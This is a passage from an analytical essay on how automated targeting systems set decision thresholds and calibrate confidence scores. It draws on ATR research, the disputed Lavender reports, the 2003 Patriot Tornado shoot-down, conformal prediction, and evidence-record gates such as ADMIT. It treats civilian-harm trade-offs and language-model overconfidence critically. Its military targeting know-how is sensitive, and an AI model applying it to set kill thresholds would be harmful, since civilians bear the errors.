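Unless the classifier improves, a stricter threshold means more missed targets. Engineers show this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of real targets a system finds against its false positive rate. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques* (Kim, 2008) describes classifiers near the left side of the graph as "conservative". They label something a target only on strong evidence, so they make few false positive errors but often miss real targets. "Liberal" classifiers, at the upper right, accept weak evidence, so they find nearly every target but also flag many harmless objects. Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier or better data.

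Wolf's example of people who match a full set of features, and are targets with 99% probability, also illustrates the trade-off. He supposes that only half of all targets show every feature, so software that flags only complete matches will miss every second target. (The 1% of mistakes is a false discovery rate, despite Wolf's name for it.)

With 1,000 real targets, such software would correctly flag 500 of them and wrongly flag about 5 civilians. Wolf then imagines a commander who finds this too restrictive and accepts anyone who shows at least 90% of the features. The software then flags more targets and more civilians. Wolf gives no figures for this step, but if it added 300 targets and 75 civilians, about 80 of the 880 people flagged would be civilians, or 9%.

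That average hides the effect of the change. Of the people the looser setting added, 20% are civilians, so the commander has accepted one more civilian for every four more targets. That makes sense only if he thinks wrongly flagging a civilian is at most four times as bad as missing a target. The cost rule should therefore apply to the weakest cases a setting admits, because an acceptable average can include a group of cases that nobody would have admitted separately. If +972's disputed account is accurate, Lavender's operators faced this choice whenever they moved the cut-off on its 1-to-100 rating.

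### Setting limits instead of prices

Trevor Laine and Kenneth Bauer of the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed a method for people who cannot agree on *F* and *M*. In their 2008 paper on automatic target recognition (ATR), *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, they accept that confusing hostile targets with friendly objects may have very serious consequences, but consider those consequences difficult to quantify. A commander sets limits on errors rather than assigning a number to the severity of each mistake, and the method searches for the system that performs best within those limits.

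Kim, who wrote his thesis under Bauer, explains the details. The system can label an object "target of the day", meaning the enemy target that the commander most wants to find, "other hostile", or "friend or neutral". It can also decline to label it. The designers can vary:

- which sensors the system uses
- the fusion rule, which combines the sensors' outputs
- the minimum number of looks at each object
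- the ROC thresholds, which control the trade-off between finding targets and raising false alarms
- the rejection thresholds, which determine when the system withholds a label.

The method maximizes the ratio of the true positive rate for targets to the expected classification time. A system that finds slightly more targets but takes twice as long would therefore score worse.

The method sets three main limits. The first is on critical errors, in which the system labels a friendly or neutral object as hostile, or a hostile object as friendly or neutral. The critical error rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of objects that received any label. The second limit is on less serious errors, such as confusing the two hostile classes. The third is on non-declarations, because a system could otherwise keep its error rate low by leaving difficult objects unlabeled.

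*Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) describes its framework as the first to combine the engineer's way of reading test results with the soldier's. The engineer's measures, such as the false positive rate, are calculated given what is really there, but the soldier sees only the label and needs to know how often such labels are right.

Laine and Bauer tried the method on radar data from 10 ground targets, collected through two polarized channels. They optimized two ways of combining the channels, Boolean rules (built from "and" and "or") and a probabilistic neural network, and then varied the important parameters. Each approach was preferable for some settings.

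Laine's dissertation also used synthetic data, in which he could control how strongly the sensors' readings were correlated. His results suggest that performance may improve when the correlation within and between radar sensors falls, as one would expect if correlated sensors tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Performance also depended on the base rate, the number of looks the system had to take, and the commander's limits on errors and non-declarations, so a test result means little without those limits.

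Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, extended the framework to types of object that were absent from the classifiers' training data. He compared a hidden Markov model, which analyses a sequence of observations, with a classifier that matches objects against stored templates. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings met all the limits with the hidden Markov model, compared with 1% for the template matcher. The size of this feasible region gives some idea of the margin for error, since a system with few acceptable settings might easily break a limit when conditions change, but it doesn't measure how good the best setting is.

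The framework avoids setting explicit weights for different errors, but its definition of a critical error weights two kinds equally. It counts a neutral vehicle labelled hostile and a hostile vehicle labelled neutral as one error each. A hypothetical system with two possible settings examines 100 hostile and 900 neutral objects and labels 800 of the 1,000.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
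| Neutral objects labelled hostile | 4 | 12 |
| Hostile objects labelled neutral | 12 | 4 |
| Hostile objects labelled correctly | 78 | 86 |
| Critical errors among labelled objects | 2% | 2% |

Both settings satisfy a 2% limit on critical errors. If they take the same time, the method will choose B because it finds more targets, although B puts three times as many neutral objects at risk of attack. If *F* is 19 times *M*, the weighted errors total 88 for A and 232 for B. A separate limit on neutral objects labelled hostile would solve the problem, but only if the commander knows to set one.

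Kim also distrusts the cost approach, calling it "very subjective" because it depends on the decision maker and the battlefield. He recommends aiming for the highest label accuracy, meaning the share of objects labelled "enemy" that really are enemies. In his simulations, cost was typically lowest where accuracy was highest, but he used only two sets of ROC curves and his own assumptions about cost. Wolf's example shows the danger of pursuing accuracy alone, because its most accurate setting misses half of the targets.

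### Whether a threshold puts a price on lives

Many people will find the cost rule repugnant because *F* seems to assign an exchange value to civilian lives. A child at the ice-cream van and an enemy launcher have no common unit of value, and Dorsey makes a similar argument about proportionality. A practical objection is that the attacker chooses *F* but the people under attack bear the consequences, so the attacker has an incentive to set it low, or to lower it after a setback.

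The usual argument is that any threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target. If a gate admits cases above a threshold *t*, the force using it is treating a wrongful strike as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed target. A force that picks 90% because it sounds high is acting as if the ratio were nine, even if it never writes the ratio down. Leaving the ratio unstated also makes the choice harder for anyone else to challenge. Setting the threshold at 100% is not a workable way to avoid the judgment, because no classification is certain and the force would never strike anything.

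The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the force has valued anyone's life. Drivers accept a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and few would agree that they had assigned a value to a life. The implied ratio also depends on the stakes. If one unit uses a 90% threshold against launchers and another uses it against supply lorries, they accept the same risk to civilians for very different military gains. Calculating the ratio is useful mainly for exposing inconsistencies like this, and cannot settle what the ratio should be.

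The main alternative is a fixed ceiling on errors. A commander may not exceed it however badly he wants the launcher, so protection for civilians does not weaken as the military stakes rise. But someone still has to choose the level, and any ceiling above zero permits some mistakes. The ceiling's effect also depends heavily on what it applies to.

| Fixed limit | If real targets become rarer | If the system examines more objects of the same mix |
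|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability for each case | The gate admits fewer cases | Wrongful strikes increase |
| False positive rate | A larger share of strikes are wrongful | Wrongful strikes increase |
| False discovery rate | The gate must become stricter | Wrongful strikes increase |
| Number of wrongful strikes | The number stays within the limit | The gate must become stricter |

A ceiling on the false positive rate is the easiest of these options to test in a laboratory, but it probably protects civilians the least, since most strikes can still be wrongful if targets are rare enough. A limit on the number of wrongful strikes protects civilians most firmly, but a force can only estimate that number beforehand and may never learn the true number afterwards.

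*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, mentions the British safety principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Following this principle, a force could prohibit any setting whose error rate exceeded a ceiling, and below the ceiling weigh the trade-offs to decide whether a further reduction was worthwhile. This resembles Wolf's reading of the law, in which feasibility matters only once an attack meets a legal minimum.

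Blanchard and colleagues base the acceptable level of risk on how likely and severe the harm is, and on how much risk a community is willing to take. They also want regulators to consider how good the knowledge behind the estimates is, which a single figure for *p* leaves out. They think many interested parties should deliberate over the level, though they acknowledge that the relevant community is hard to identify for a weapon used across borders. Civilians near the target have an obvious claim to belong to that community, but they are the least likely to be consulted in a war.

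### How volume multiplies mistakes

The number of errors depends on both the error rate and the number of cases. If 5% of a force's strikes are wrongful and it strikes 10 targets a week, it makes about one wrongful strike every two weeks. At 100 targets a day, it makes about five a day.

Software makes this more likely because it can process far more cases than analysts. Wolf points out that there is no intrinsic reason for software classification to produce more false positives than a traditional human method. But even a more accurate method can do more harm in total. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 50 targets a month and 10% are mistakes, while analysts with software approve 1,000 a month and 5% are mistakes. The error rate halves, but the number of mistakes rises from 5 to 50 a month.

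Examining more objects can also raise the false discovery rate. The improved system from earlier found 900 targets among 100,000 objects and wrongly flagged 99 others. Suppose its users add 900,000 objects from places where only one object in 1,000 is a target. The system will find 810 more targets and wrongly flag 899 more objects. In total, it will have found almost twice as many targets but wrongly flagged about ten times as many objects. The false discovery rate will have risen from 10% to 37%, although the detection rate and the false positive rate have not changed.

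Continuous surveillance has a similar effect on individuals. If a system has a 0.1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a harmless van that passes through once a day for a year has a 31% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The errors probably would not be independent, because the same van tends to look the same each day. In that case, the false flags would fall repeatedly on a smaller number of vehicles.

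Under the cost rule, volume alone is no reason to change the threshold if every case passes the same test and the costs stay the same. A defender of high-volume targeting could fairly point out that the extra strikes also hit more real targets, 950 a month in the example compared with 45. But the costs are unlikely to stay the same. If a commander attacks the most important targets first, each further target matters less to his plan, so *M* falls as he works down the list and the threshold should rise.

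Anyone who limits the number of wrongful strikes has to tighten the gate as approvals rise, even if *M* does not change. To stay at 5 wrongful strikes a month while approvals rose from 50 to 1,000, the force in the example would need to cut its false discovery rate from 10% to 0.5%.

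## When a confidence score can be relied on

The rule for setting a threshold uses *p*, the probability that the vehicle behind the farm is a launcher. The crew has only the classifier's score of 0.8, and *p* could be much higher or lower.

Leap (2008) points out in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems* that no generally accepted method exists for determining how much confidence a classifier's output deserves. He wrote this dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, under the same supervisor as Kim. One difficulty is that soldiers often use a system in surroundings quite different from those where engineers tested it.

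### How software arrives at a score

Leap's radar classifier distinguishes ten types of vehicle, five hostile and five friendly, and stores average values of ten radar features for each type. For a new object, it calculates a squared distance *M* from each type's averages, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. It then converts each distance into a likelihood roughly proportional to e^(−*M*/2), which falls steeply as the distance grows. It divides each type's likelihood by the total for all ten types, so the ten results add up to 1. The score for "hostile" is the sum of the five hostile types' results.

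This calculation treats all ten types as equally common, which sets the probability that an object is hostile at one half before the radar has measured anything. A hostile score of 0.9 means only that the radar data are nine times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a friendly one. If one object in 100 is hostile, the same data give odds of 9 to 99 that the object is hostile, or a probability of about 8%.

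### Calibration error and recalibration

Engineers can check scores against what the objects turned out to be. They group test cases with similar scores and find the gap between the score and the observed share of launchers in each group. The average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, is the calibration error. In this hypothetical test, a classifier has scored 1,000 vehicles.

| Launcher score | Vehicles | Actual launchers | Observed share | Gap |
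|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.30 | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 percentage points. That average is misleading for a gate with a 95% threshold, which admits only the vehicles in the first row. Its users would expect 10 of those 200 vehicles to be harmless, but 40 are.

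A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful either. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 520 are launchers, so if the software gave every vehicle a score of 0.52, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone tell a launcher from a van. Leap makes the same objection to a related measure, the "binned error in the posteriors", which does not measure how well the scores separate the classes.

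Engineers recalibrate a classifier using held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that were not used in training. The simplest correction replaces each score with the share observed in its group, so 0.95 becomes 0.80. A common alternative, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds for each score by a single constant chosen to fit the held-out cases. With a constant of 2, the scores in the table become 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40. The first two are now close to the observed shares, but the third, which was right before, is now 10 points too high. Temperature scaling also leaves the vehicles in the same order, so a classifier that often ranks vans above launchers will still do so.

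The correction works only while new cases resemble the held-out ones. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how AI performance can drop quickly outside the conditions of training, even when a person would think the difference irrelevant. In their example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning could fit the weapon so closely to the European tests that it does worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical landscapes. Held-out images from the same European tests would not reveal the problem.

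### Confidence stated by language models

A large language model can also state its confidence in its answer, for example "I am 95% sure that this is a launcher". Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one such model, Defense Llama from the American company Scale AI, as demonstrated for uses that include targeting.

The stated percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The model also has no natural tendency to decline to answer, because it was trained to continue text.

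Tests support part of this argument. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models for their confidence and graded the replies with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a random baseline.

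An accurate model can score badly if its confidence is too high. A model that is right 70% of the time but always assigns 99% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%.

The confidence scores that smaller models give can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave near-maximum scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A threshold on those scores would admit almost everything. The probabilities that a model calculates internally while choosing its words distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This suggests that a gate's designers should use those probabilities where they can access them, and still calibrate them on the task.

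Neither work tested a targeting system, so their figures do not show how far off a stated confidence would be for the vehicle behind the farm. They are still good reason for a force not to use that percentage in a gate until someone has checked the system's scores against known outcomes.

### Objects of no known class

Leap's classifier also assumes that every object belongs to one of its ten types. Suppose it is given an ice-cream van, which is none of these. With ten features, a typical launcher has a squared distance of about 10 from the launcher averages. The van's squared distance is 100 from the launcher averages and 110 from the averages of the next closest type, so it resembles neither. But if the features vary equally within each type, the launcher's likelihood is e^5, or about 148, times the other's. If the remaining types are much further away, the van gets a launcher score of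 99.3%.

The classifier has no class for vans, so it divided all of its confidence among ten wrong classes and gave nearly all of it to the closest match. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% would not reject this classification. Recalibration would not help much either if the held-out data contained no vans.

Engineers call the types in the training data "in-library" and everything else "out-of-library". *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination* (Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein, 1997) describes an early attempt to separate the two. The network first picks the best-matching aircraft type. It then measures how closely the radar data fit the ranges recorded for that type in training, and makes no prediction if the fit is too poor. In one simulation with 36 aircraft shapes, the network accepted 84% of familiar aircraft after a single view, but it also accepted 33% of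 unfamiliar ones. After 100 views, or five seconds of observation, the figures were 98% and 3%.

Real radar data proved harder. Leap used profiles of vehicles taken from two radar polarizations, with ten known types and five that he kept out of training. He first reran a method by Mark Friend. For each known type, it finds the greatest distance at which the classifier still identified a training example correctly, and any object further than that from its best-matching type counts as out-of-library. With one look at each object, this rule sorted known from unknown correctly about 70% of the time. That is a weak result, because two-thirds of the vehicles were of known types, so calling everything known would have been right 67% of the time. With ten looks, accuracy fell to about 60%. With more looks, the rule caught more of the unknown vehicles but also rejected more of the known ones.

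Friend's rule makes no allowance for doubt about whether an object belongs to a known type. Leap therefore proposed an out-of-library non-declaration, in which the system withholds a decision because the object lies where known and unknown types may overlap. An ordinary non-declaration applies when an object lies between two known types. A vehicle that could be either a launcher or a tank may be a lawful target under both labels, but one that may be neither might not be lawful to target.

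To train a detector for unknown objects, Leap needed examples of them, which by definition he did not have. He laid a grid over the possible feature values and treated points far from every known type as examples of the unknown. He trained a neural network to tell those points from the ones near a known type. On artificial data with two features, the network was right 85% of the time. On the radar data it was right only about 50% of the time, even at a favourable viewing angle, because the unknown vehicles' features overlapped heavily with those of the known ones. Leap dropped the detector for the rest of his radar experiments, so he demonstrated the out-of-library non-declaration only on artificial data.

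Turnbaugh (2009), a colleague at the institute, took a different approach in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*. He gave each known type its own detector, trained to tell that type from the other nine. The classifier names a type, and that type's detector then accepts or rejects the object. He combined this with a better classifier and tested the system on the same five unknown types. He trained it on images taken with the radar pointing 6 to 8 degrees below the horizontal, then repeated the test with images taken at 10 degrees. The table gives the share of unknown vehicles the system flagged as unknown when it used his preferred way of combining the two polarizations.

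| Looks at each vehicle | 6 to 8 degrees | 10 degrees |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66% | 53% |
| 2 | 70% | 59% |
| 5 | 86% | 78% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% |

A change of a few degrees therefore made the system noticeably worse at detecting unknown vehicles. The shares in the table also need careful reading, because a detector can flag many unknown vehicles by rejecting most images. Turnbaugh tested the better of his two detectors separately and reports that it was right 81% of the time, but by his counts it accepted only 322 of 3,600 images of known vehicles. Five-sixths of the images in that test showed unknown vehicles, so rejecting every image would have been right 83% of the time.

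All five unknown types were military vehicles, such as a troop transport and a missile reload vehicle. The results show how the system handles unfamiliar military vehicles, but not whether it would reject civilian ones such as a school bus.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, adds this ability to an existing classifier. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to build on a model that already predicts well, without solving the prediction problem again.

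In the simplest version, engineers measure how badly the classifier's scores fit the true label of each held-out case. One measure of misfit is 1 minus the score of the true label. Suppose there are 99 held-out vehicles and the engineers want a set of labels that includes the right one 90% of the time. They rank the misfits and take the 90th smallest, say 0.75. For each new vehicle, they keep every label with a misfit of 0.75 or less, which means a score of at least 0.25.

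A vehicle that scores 0.80 for launcher, 0.15 for van and 0.05 for lorry gets the set {launcher}. A vehicle in fog that scores 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets {launcher, van}. A gate could admit a case only if every label in its set is a lawful target. It would then hold the second case because its set includes van.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time, on average, even if the original scores are badly calibrated. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) states that this average is taken over both the new cases and the held-out data. For some kinds of object, the set may contain the true label much less often. If the sets are correct for 95% of 900 lorries but only 45% of 100 vans, the overall rate is still 90%, but the sets for 55 of the vans leave out "van".

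The 90% also applies to everything the system examines, not specifically to the cases a gate admits. If launchers are rare, most of the sets that contain only "launcher" could be wrong while the overall guarantee still holds. Assuming that 90% of the admitted cases are correct is like mistaking a false positive rate for a false discovery rate.

The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same mix as the held-out ones. It lapses if the force moves to another district, the season changes or the enemy fields new vehicles. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) warns that such a shift can make the sets inaccurate. It also notes that engineers in imaging need examples with known answers, which are hard to obtain. A force recalibrating after a move would have the same problem, because it would need confirmed identities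 for vehicles in the new district. If an object belongs to no class on the list, no set of listed labels can contain the right one.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to aerial images, a task closer to targeting. It stresses that the usefulness of the sets depends heavily on the measure of misfit. Some measures add up the scores from the most likely label downwards, and one version penalises very large sets. The choice matters for a gate because sets that nearly always include a civilian label would put almost every case on hold.

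### Signs that civilians share

Even a well-calibrated score is only as reliable as the features it is based on. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone or something a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy because it indicates membership in the enemy's armed forces, and that membership makes a soldier a lawful target. In a war between regular armies, uniforms are so reliable that the distinction hardly matters, but members of armed groups often wear none and may deliberately avoid other identifying signs.

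Software can combine many weak signs into a "composite proxy feature". In Wolf's hypothetical example, someone who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine signs the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it is 70%. A sign can also sharply lower the probability. If the group has almost no female members, being a woman might cut it to 0.1%.

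Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose one resident in 100 belongs to an armed group, and each of ten signs is twice as common among members as among other residents. If the signs are independent, showing all ten multiplies the odds of membership by 2^10 = 1,024. The initial odds of 1 to 99 become 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

The signs may not be independent, though. If five of the ten usually appear together because they share a cause, they amount to a single sign, so the person has shown six separate signs and the probability is only 39%. Checking calibration on good held-out data could reveal this mistake, since far fewer than 91% of such people would be members.

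A change in civilian behaviour is harder to catch. According to media reports that Wolf cites, the signs Israel used included changing phones every few months, changing address often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. War can make all three common among civilians, as families flee their homes, lose their phones and join neighbourhood groups to find food or shelter. If two of the ten signs became as common among civilians as among members, the probability for someone with all ten would fall from 91% to 72%. The software would still calculate 91%, because its arithmetic would be correct for the old data.

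The score may also measure the wrong thing. In +972's disputed account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives and then searched for them in the general population. If a list of known members also included civilians who worked for the same organisation, a system trained on it could be perfectly calibrated for membership of the list and still give high scores to people nobody may lawfully attack. On a scale from 1 to 100, a rating of 90 means a 90% probability only if someone has checked it against reliable information about who the people were. A score that was reliable in tests can also become misleading if someone deliberately deceives the sensors.

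### The 2003 Patriot shoot-down

During the invasion of Iraq, in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

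The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that the immediate cause was this misidentification, by a battery following its rules of engagement for self-defence. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that several factors contributed. One was the failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which identifies an aircraft as friendly. Another was the Patriot's "wide classification criteria" for recognising anti-radiation missiles, as The Register (2004) reported from his statement.

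These criteria worked as a target profile. The inquiry's findings are consistent with the radar having measured everything correctly, because a Tornado flying home could meet criteria meant for missiles. The missing IFF signal was a proxy feature that fits both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with a fault. FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power failure and that the crew had thought the equipment was working normally.

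The base rate matters here too. Suppose the criteria fit one in 50 friendly flights and IFF fails on one flight in 100, independently. Of 10,000 friendly flights, two would match the profile and give no friendly signal. If the enemy fired one anti-radiation missile in the same period, only one of the three matches would be a missile.

The operators had little chance to make up for this. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. FlightGlobal also cites a separate report in which US Central Command concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the key factors. The two findings are compatible, since operators who follow their procedures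 exactly may still shoot down a friendly aircraft if it fits the profile those procedures rely on.

A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that the criteria were so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet them. The RAF responded by planning new IFF equipment for all its Tornado GR4s. This would make a missing IFF signal less likely but would not narrow the criteria.

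## What evidence must stand behind the score

A single score for the Tornado would not have shown the Patriot crew how little evidence supported it. A gate can test whether a score has enough support if it also receives the evidence record. The record lists each item of evidence, who or what produced it and when, any contrary evidence, and any checks that have not been made. The legal duty to verify already includes assessing reliability, and some of that assessment is simple enough to automate.

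### When two sources are one

Suppose one vehicle in 100 in a district is a rocket launcher, so the odds that any given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. An infrared camera flags a vehicle behind a farm. The camera is 20 times as likely to flag a launcher as anything else, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Then a villager tells an officer that he has seen a launcher there, and his report also has a likelihood ratio of 20. If he saw the vehicle for himself, the odds become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%.

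Now suppose he never saw the launcher. An officer who had looked at the infrared image asked him whether the launcher was still there, and he said yes to get rid of the officer. He would have said yes whatever the officer had asked about, so his report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17%. In both versions, the file contains two matching reports, one from a sensor and one from a person.

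The general rule is

final odds = initial odds × ratio for the first report × ratio for the second report, given the first.

The last term measures how much more likely the second report is if the target is a launcher than if it is another vehicle, given the first report.

| Second report | Its ratio, given the first | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 20 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
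| Partly shares the first one's errors | 3 | 60 to 99 | 38% |
| Repeats the first | 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |

Even the probability in the top row is below a 95% threshold. A third independent source of the same quality would raise it to about 99%, but three copies of one observation would leave it at 17%.

The middle row is probably the most common case in practice and the hardest to spot. Two analysts who study the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake. So will two sensors that share no parts, if the enemy has put a heater inside a plywood launcher to fool them both. Two sources are independent only if one being wrong about a harmless vehicle doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong about it too.

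Software can hide the fact that several documents repeat one observation. A database entry may be copied into a second database and then into a summary written by a language model, so that a search returns three documents. A gate can guard against this by tracing every item to the original observation and counting observations rather than documents. Tracing will not expose a decoy like the plywood launcher, which can fool several sources separately. To account for such decoys, somebody has to use cases with known answers to estimate how often the sources fail together, or else cautiously count sources open to the same deception as one.

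### Origin and age

Evidence can be traced only if each item carries a record of its origin. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI recommendations to industrial plant operators, calls for software to separate trusted sensor channels, retrieved documents, user-typed text, stale values and a model's own unsupported statements. Trust in an item depends on where it came from, never on a model's description of it as trustworthy. For example, a language model's statement that several sources confirm a launcher does not count as another source.

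An item of evidence also needs the date when someone observed the site. A target record may show when someone entered the data and when someone last opened or reviewed the file, but those dates have little bearing on whether the facts still hold. Correcting the spelling of a place name, for example, updates the file without adding a new observation.

How quickly evidence goes stale depends on the target. A vehicle sighting may be worthless after an hour, while a building usually keeps its purpose for years. Over a long list of buildings, though, the exceptions add up. Suppose 2% of military sites change use each year. After ten years, about 18% have changed, so roughly 180 of 1,000 records describe a use that has ended. Some of those sites will have passed to another military user and some to civilians. A classification that was 99% certain when an analyst made it is then only about 81% certain,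 but a classifier working from the old image will still return 0.99.

A gate could lower the probability as evidence ages, or set a maximum age for each type of target and hold any target whose evidence is older. The second rule is cruder but easier to audit. But it must define what counts as renewing the evidence, because a reviewer who rereads an old file and marks it "confirmed" has observed nothing new.

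### Missing, contrary and conflicting evidence

Suppose the vehicle behind the farm has an 80% probability of being a launcher rather than a van, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that nine out of ten clear pictures of launchers show launch rails. A drone takes a clear picture that shows no rails. That result is about a tenth as likely for a launcher as for a van, so the odds drop to 0.4 to 1 and the probability to 29%. If fog had hidden the roof, the picture would have added nothing and the probability would still be 80%. A database field reading "launch rails: not detected" could describe either the clear picture or the foggy one.

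*Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a notation that distinguishes such cases. The paper is not about targeting but about protecting the environment in which developers teach an AI system, for example by controlling who may change its policy. The notation records whether anything supports each requirement and whether anything counts against it. These two yes-or-no answers give four values, which the last column applies to the requirement "the vehicle has launch rails".

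| Support | Against | Value | The vehicle |
|:---:|:---:|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unknown | Nobody has had a clear view of the roof |
| 1 | 0 | Confirmed | A clear picture shows rails |
| 0 | 1 | Refuted | A clear picture shows a bare roof |
| 1 | 1 | Inconsistent | One picture shows rails, another a bare roof |

Their gate admits only "confirmed". A gate that checks only the first column would also admit "inconsistent", because a conflict includes support. A system that adds up points in favour of a target has the same defect, because the bare roof adds no points but subtracts none.

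Drechsler and Plump combine observations by keeping every 1 from either side, so a single contrary observation changes "confirmed" to "inconsistent" and withdraws permission. New evidence can close an open gate, which a running total of support cannot do. They also prove that admitting any value except "confirmed" would break their model's security rules, because someone whose identity was in doubt could then change the policy.

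The four values also call for different next steps. Missing evidence is a reason to look again, and a conflict is a reason to find out which observation is wrong. Merging the requirements into one verdict can lose this distinction. Under the scheme's rule for "and", combining an unknown requirement with an inconsistent one gives "refuted". A gate that acted on the merged verdict might dismiss a vehicle it should have held, so the gate must keep a separate result for each requirement.

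A probability alone also doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. Suppose the odds that a vehicle is a launcher rather than a van start at 1 to 99. If one report favours "launcher" by 20 to 1 and another favours "van" by 20 to 1, the odds return to 1 to 99, the same as for a vehicle nobody has examined.

However, the scheme does not measure the strength of evidence. A blurred frame and an hour of clear video each count as a 1, so somebody must first decide what is good enough to count. The scheme also gives a veto to every party whose observations enter the record. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that one source could block everything, and they want limits on who may contribute and a deadline for resolving conflicts. In war, the enemy would be one of the contributors and might disguise a launcher by painting a serving hatch on its side.

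Their own tests found a gap that matters for any gate. A search of 6,262 possible program states and more than 72 million transitions found no breach of the rules they had written. But it also found 21,708 cases in which the program let an authorised user run a tool or export data although nothing had confirmed the source of the instruction. The rules checked who was asking but not where the instruction came from. They closed the gap by adding one line of code that also required a confirmed source for these operations. A targeting system could have the same gap if an authorised analyst could nominate a target on a tip whose origin nobody had checked.

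### Two civilian gates that test the record

Engineers have built at least two gates of this kind for AI agents in civilian work. Nobody has tested either on targeting.

The first is ADMIT, short for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions, the set of checks that the chemical-plant framework *OperAItor* applies to the record behind each command. There are up to five gates:

- T0 checks that the record is complete and that its references lead somewhere.
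- T1 checks that the cited evidence is in the trusted log and is of the kind that the command requires. Opening an emergency valve, for instance, requires pressure readings. The agent's own diagnosis counts only as a hypothesis.
- T2 checks that the record identifies the relevant hazard.
- T3 checks authority, operating mode, required procedures, confidence and reversibility.
- T4, which is optional, simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the command.

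Misra and colleagues give no overall score to a record that fails any gate, however strong it is at the others. A weighted average might have let a fluent explanation offset a missing measurement. They also treat "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor.

*OperAItor* tested the checks in a simulated plant with 20 fault scenarios, four language models and several ways of vetting commands. Without any agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops in the main test series.

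| Model | No vetting | Second opinion from the same model | T0 to T3 | T0 to T4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The checks helped the smallest model a great deal and the others little or not at all. Even the large effect is hard to interpret, because filling in a structured record may have guided the small model towards a usable command, in which case the checks account for only part of the improvement. Each combination ran only once per scenario, and the simulated plant was paused while the software computed its response. In a separate test with deliberately inadmissible proposals, the checks blocked 12 of 20.

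T0 to T3 test whether the paperwork supports an action, so a well-documented action can still do harm. The result also depends on the rules and reference data that people wrote for the plant. Misra and colleagues have published two such sets, both from their own project, and do not claim that the method works in other industries.

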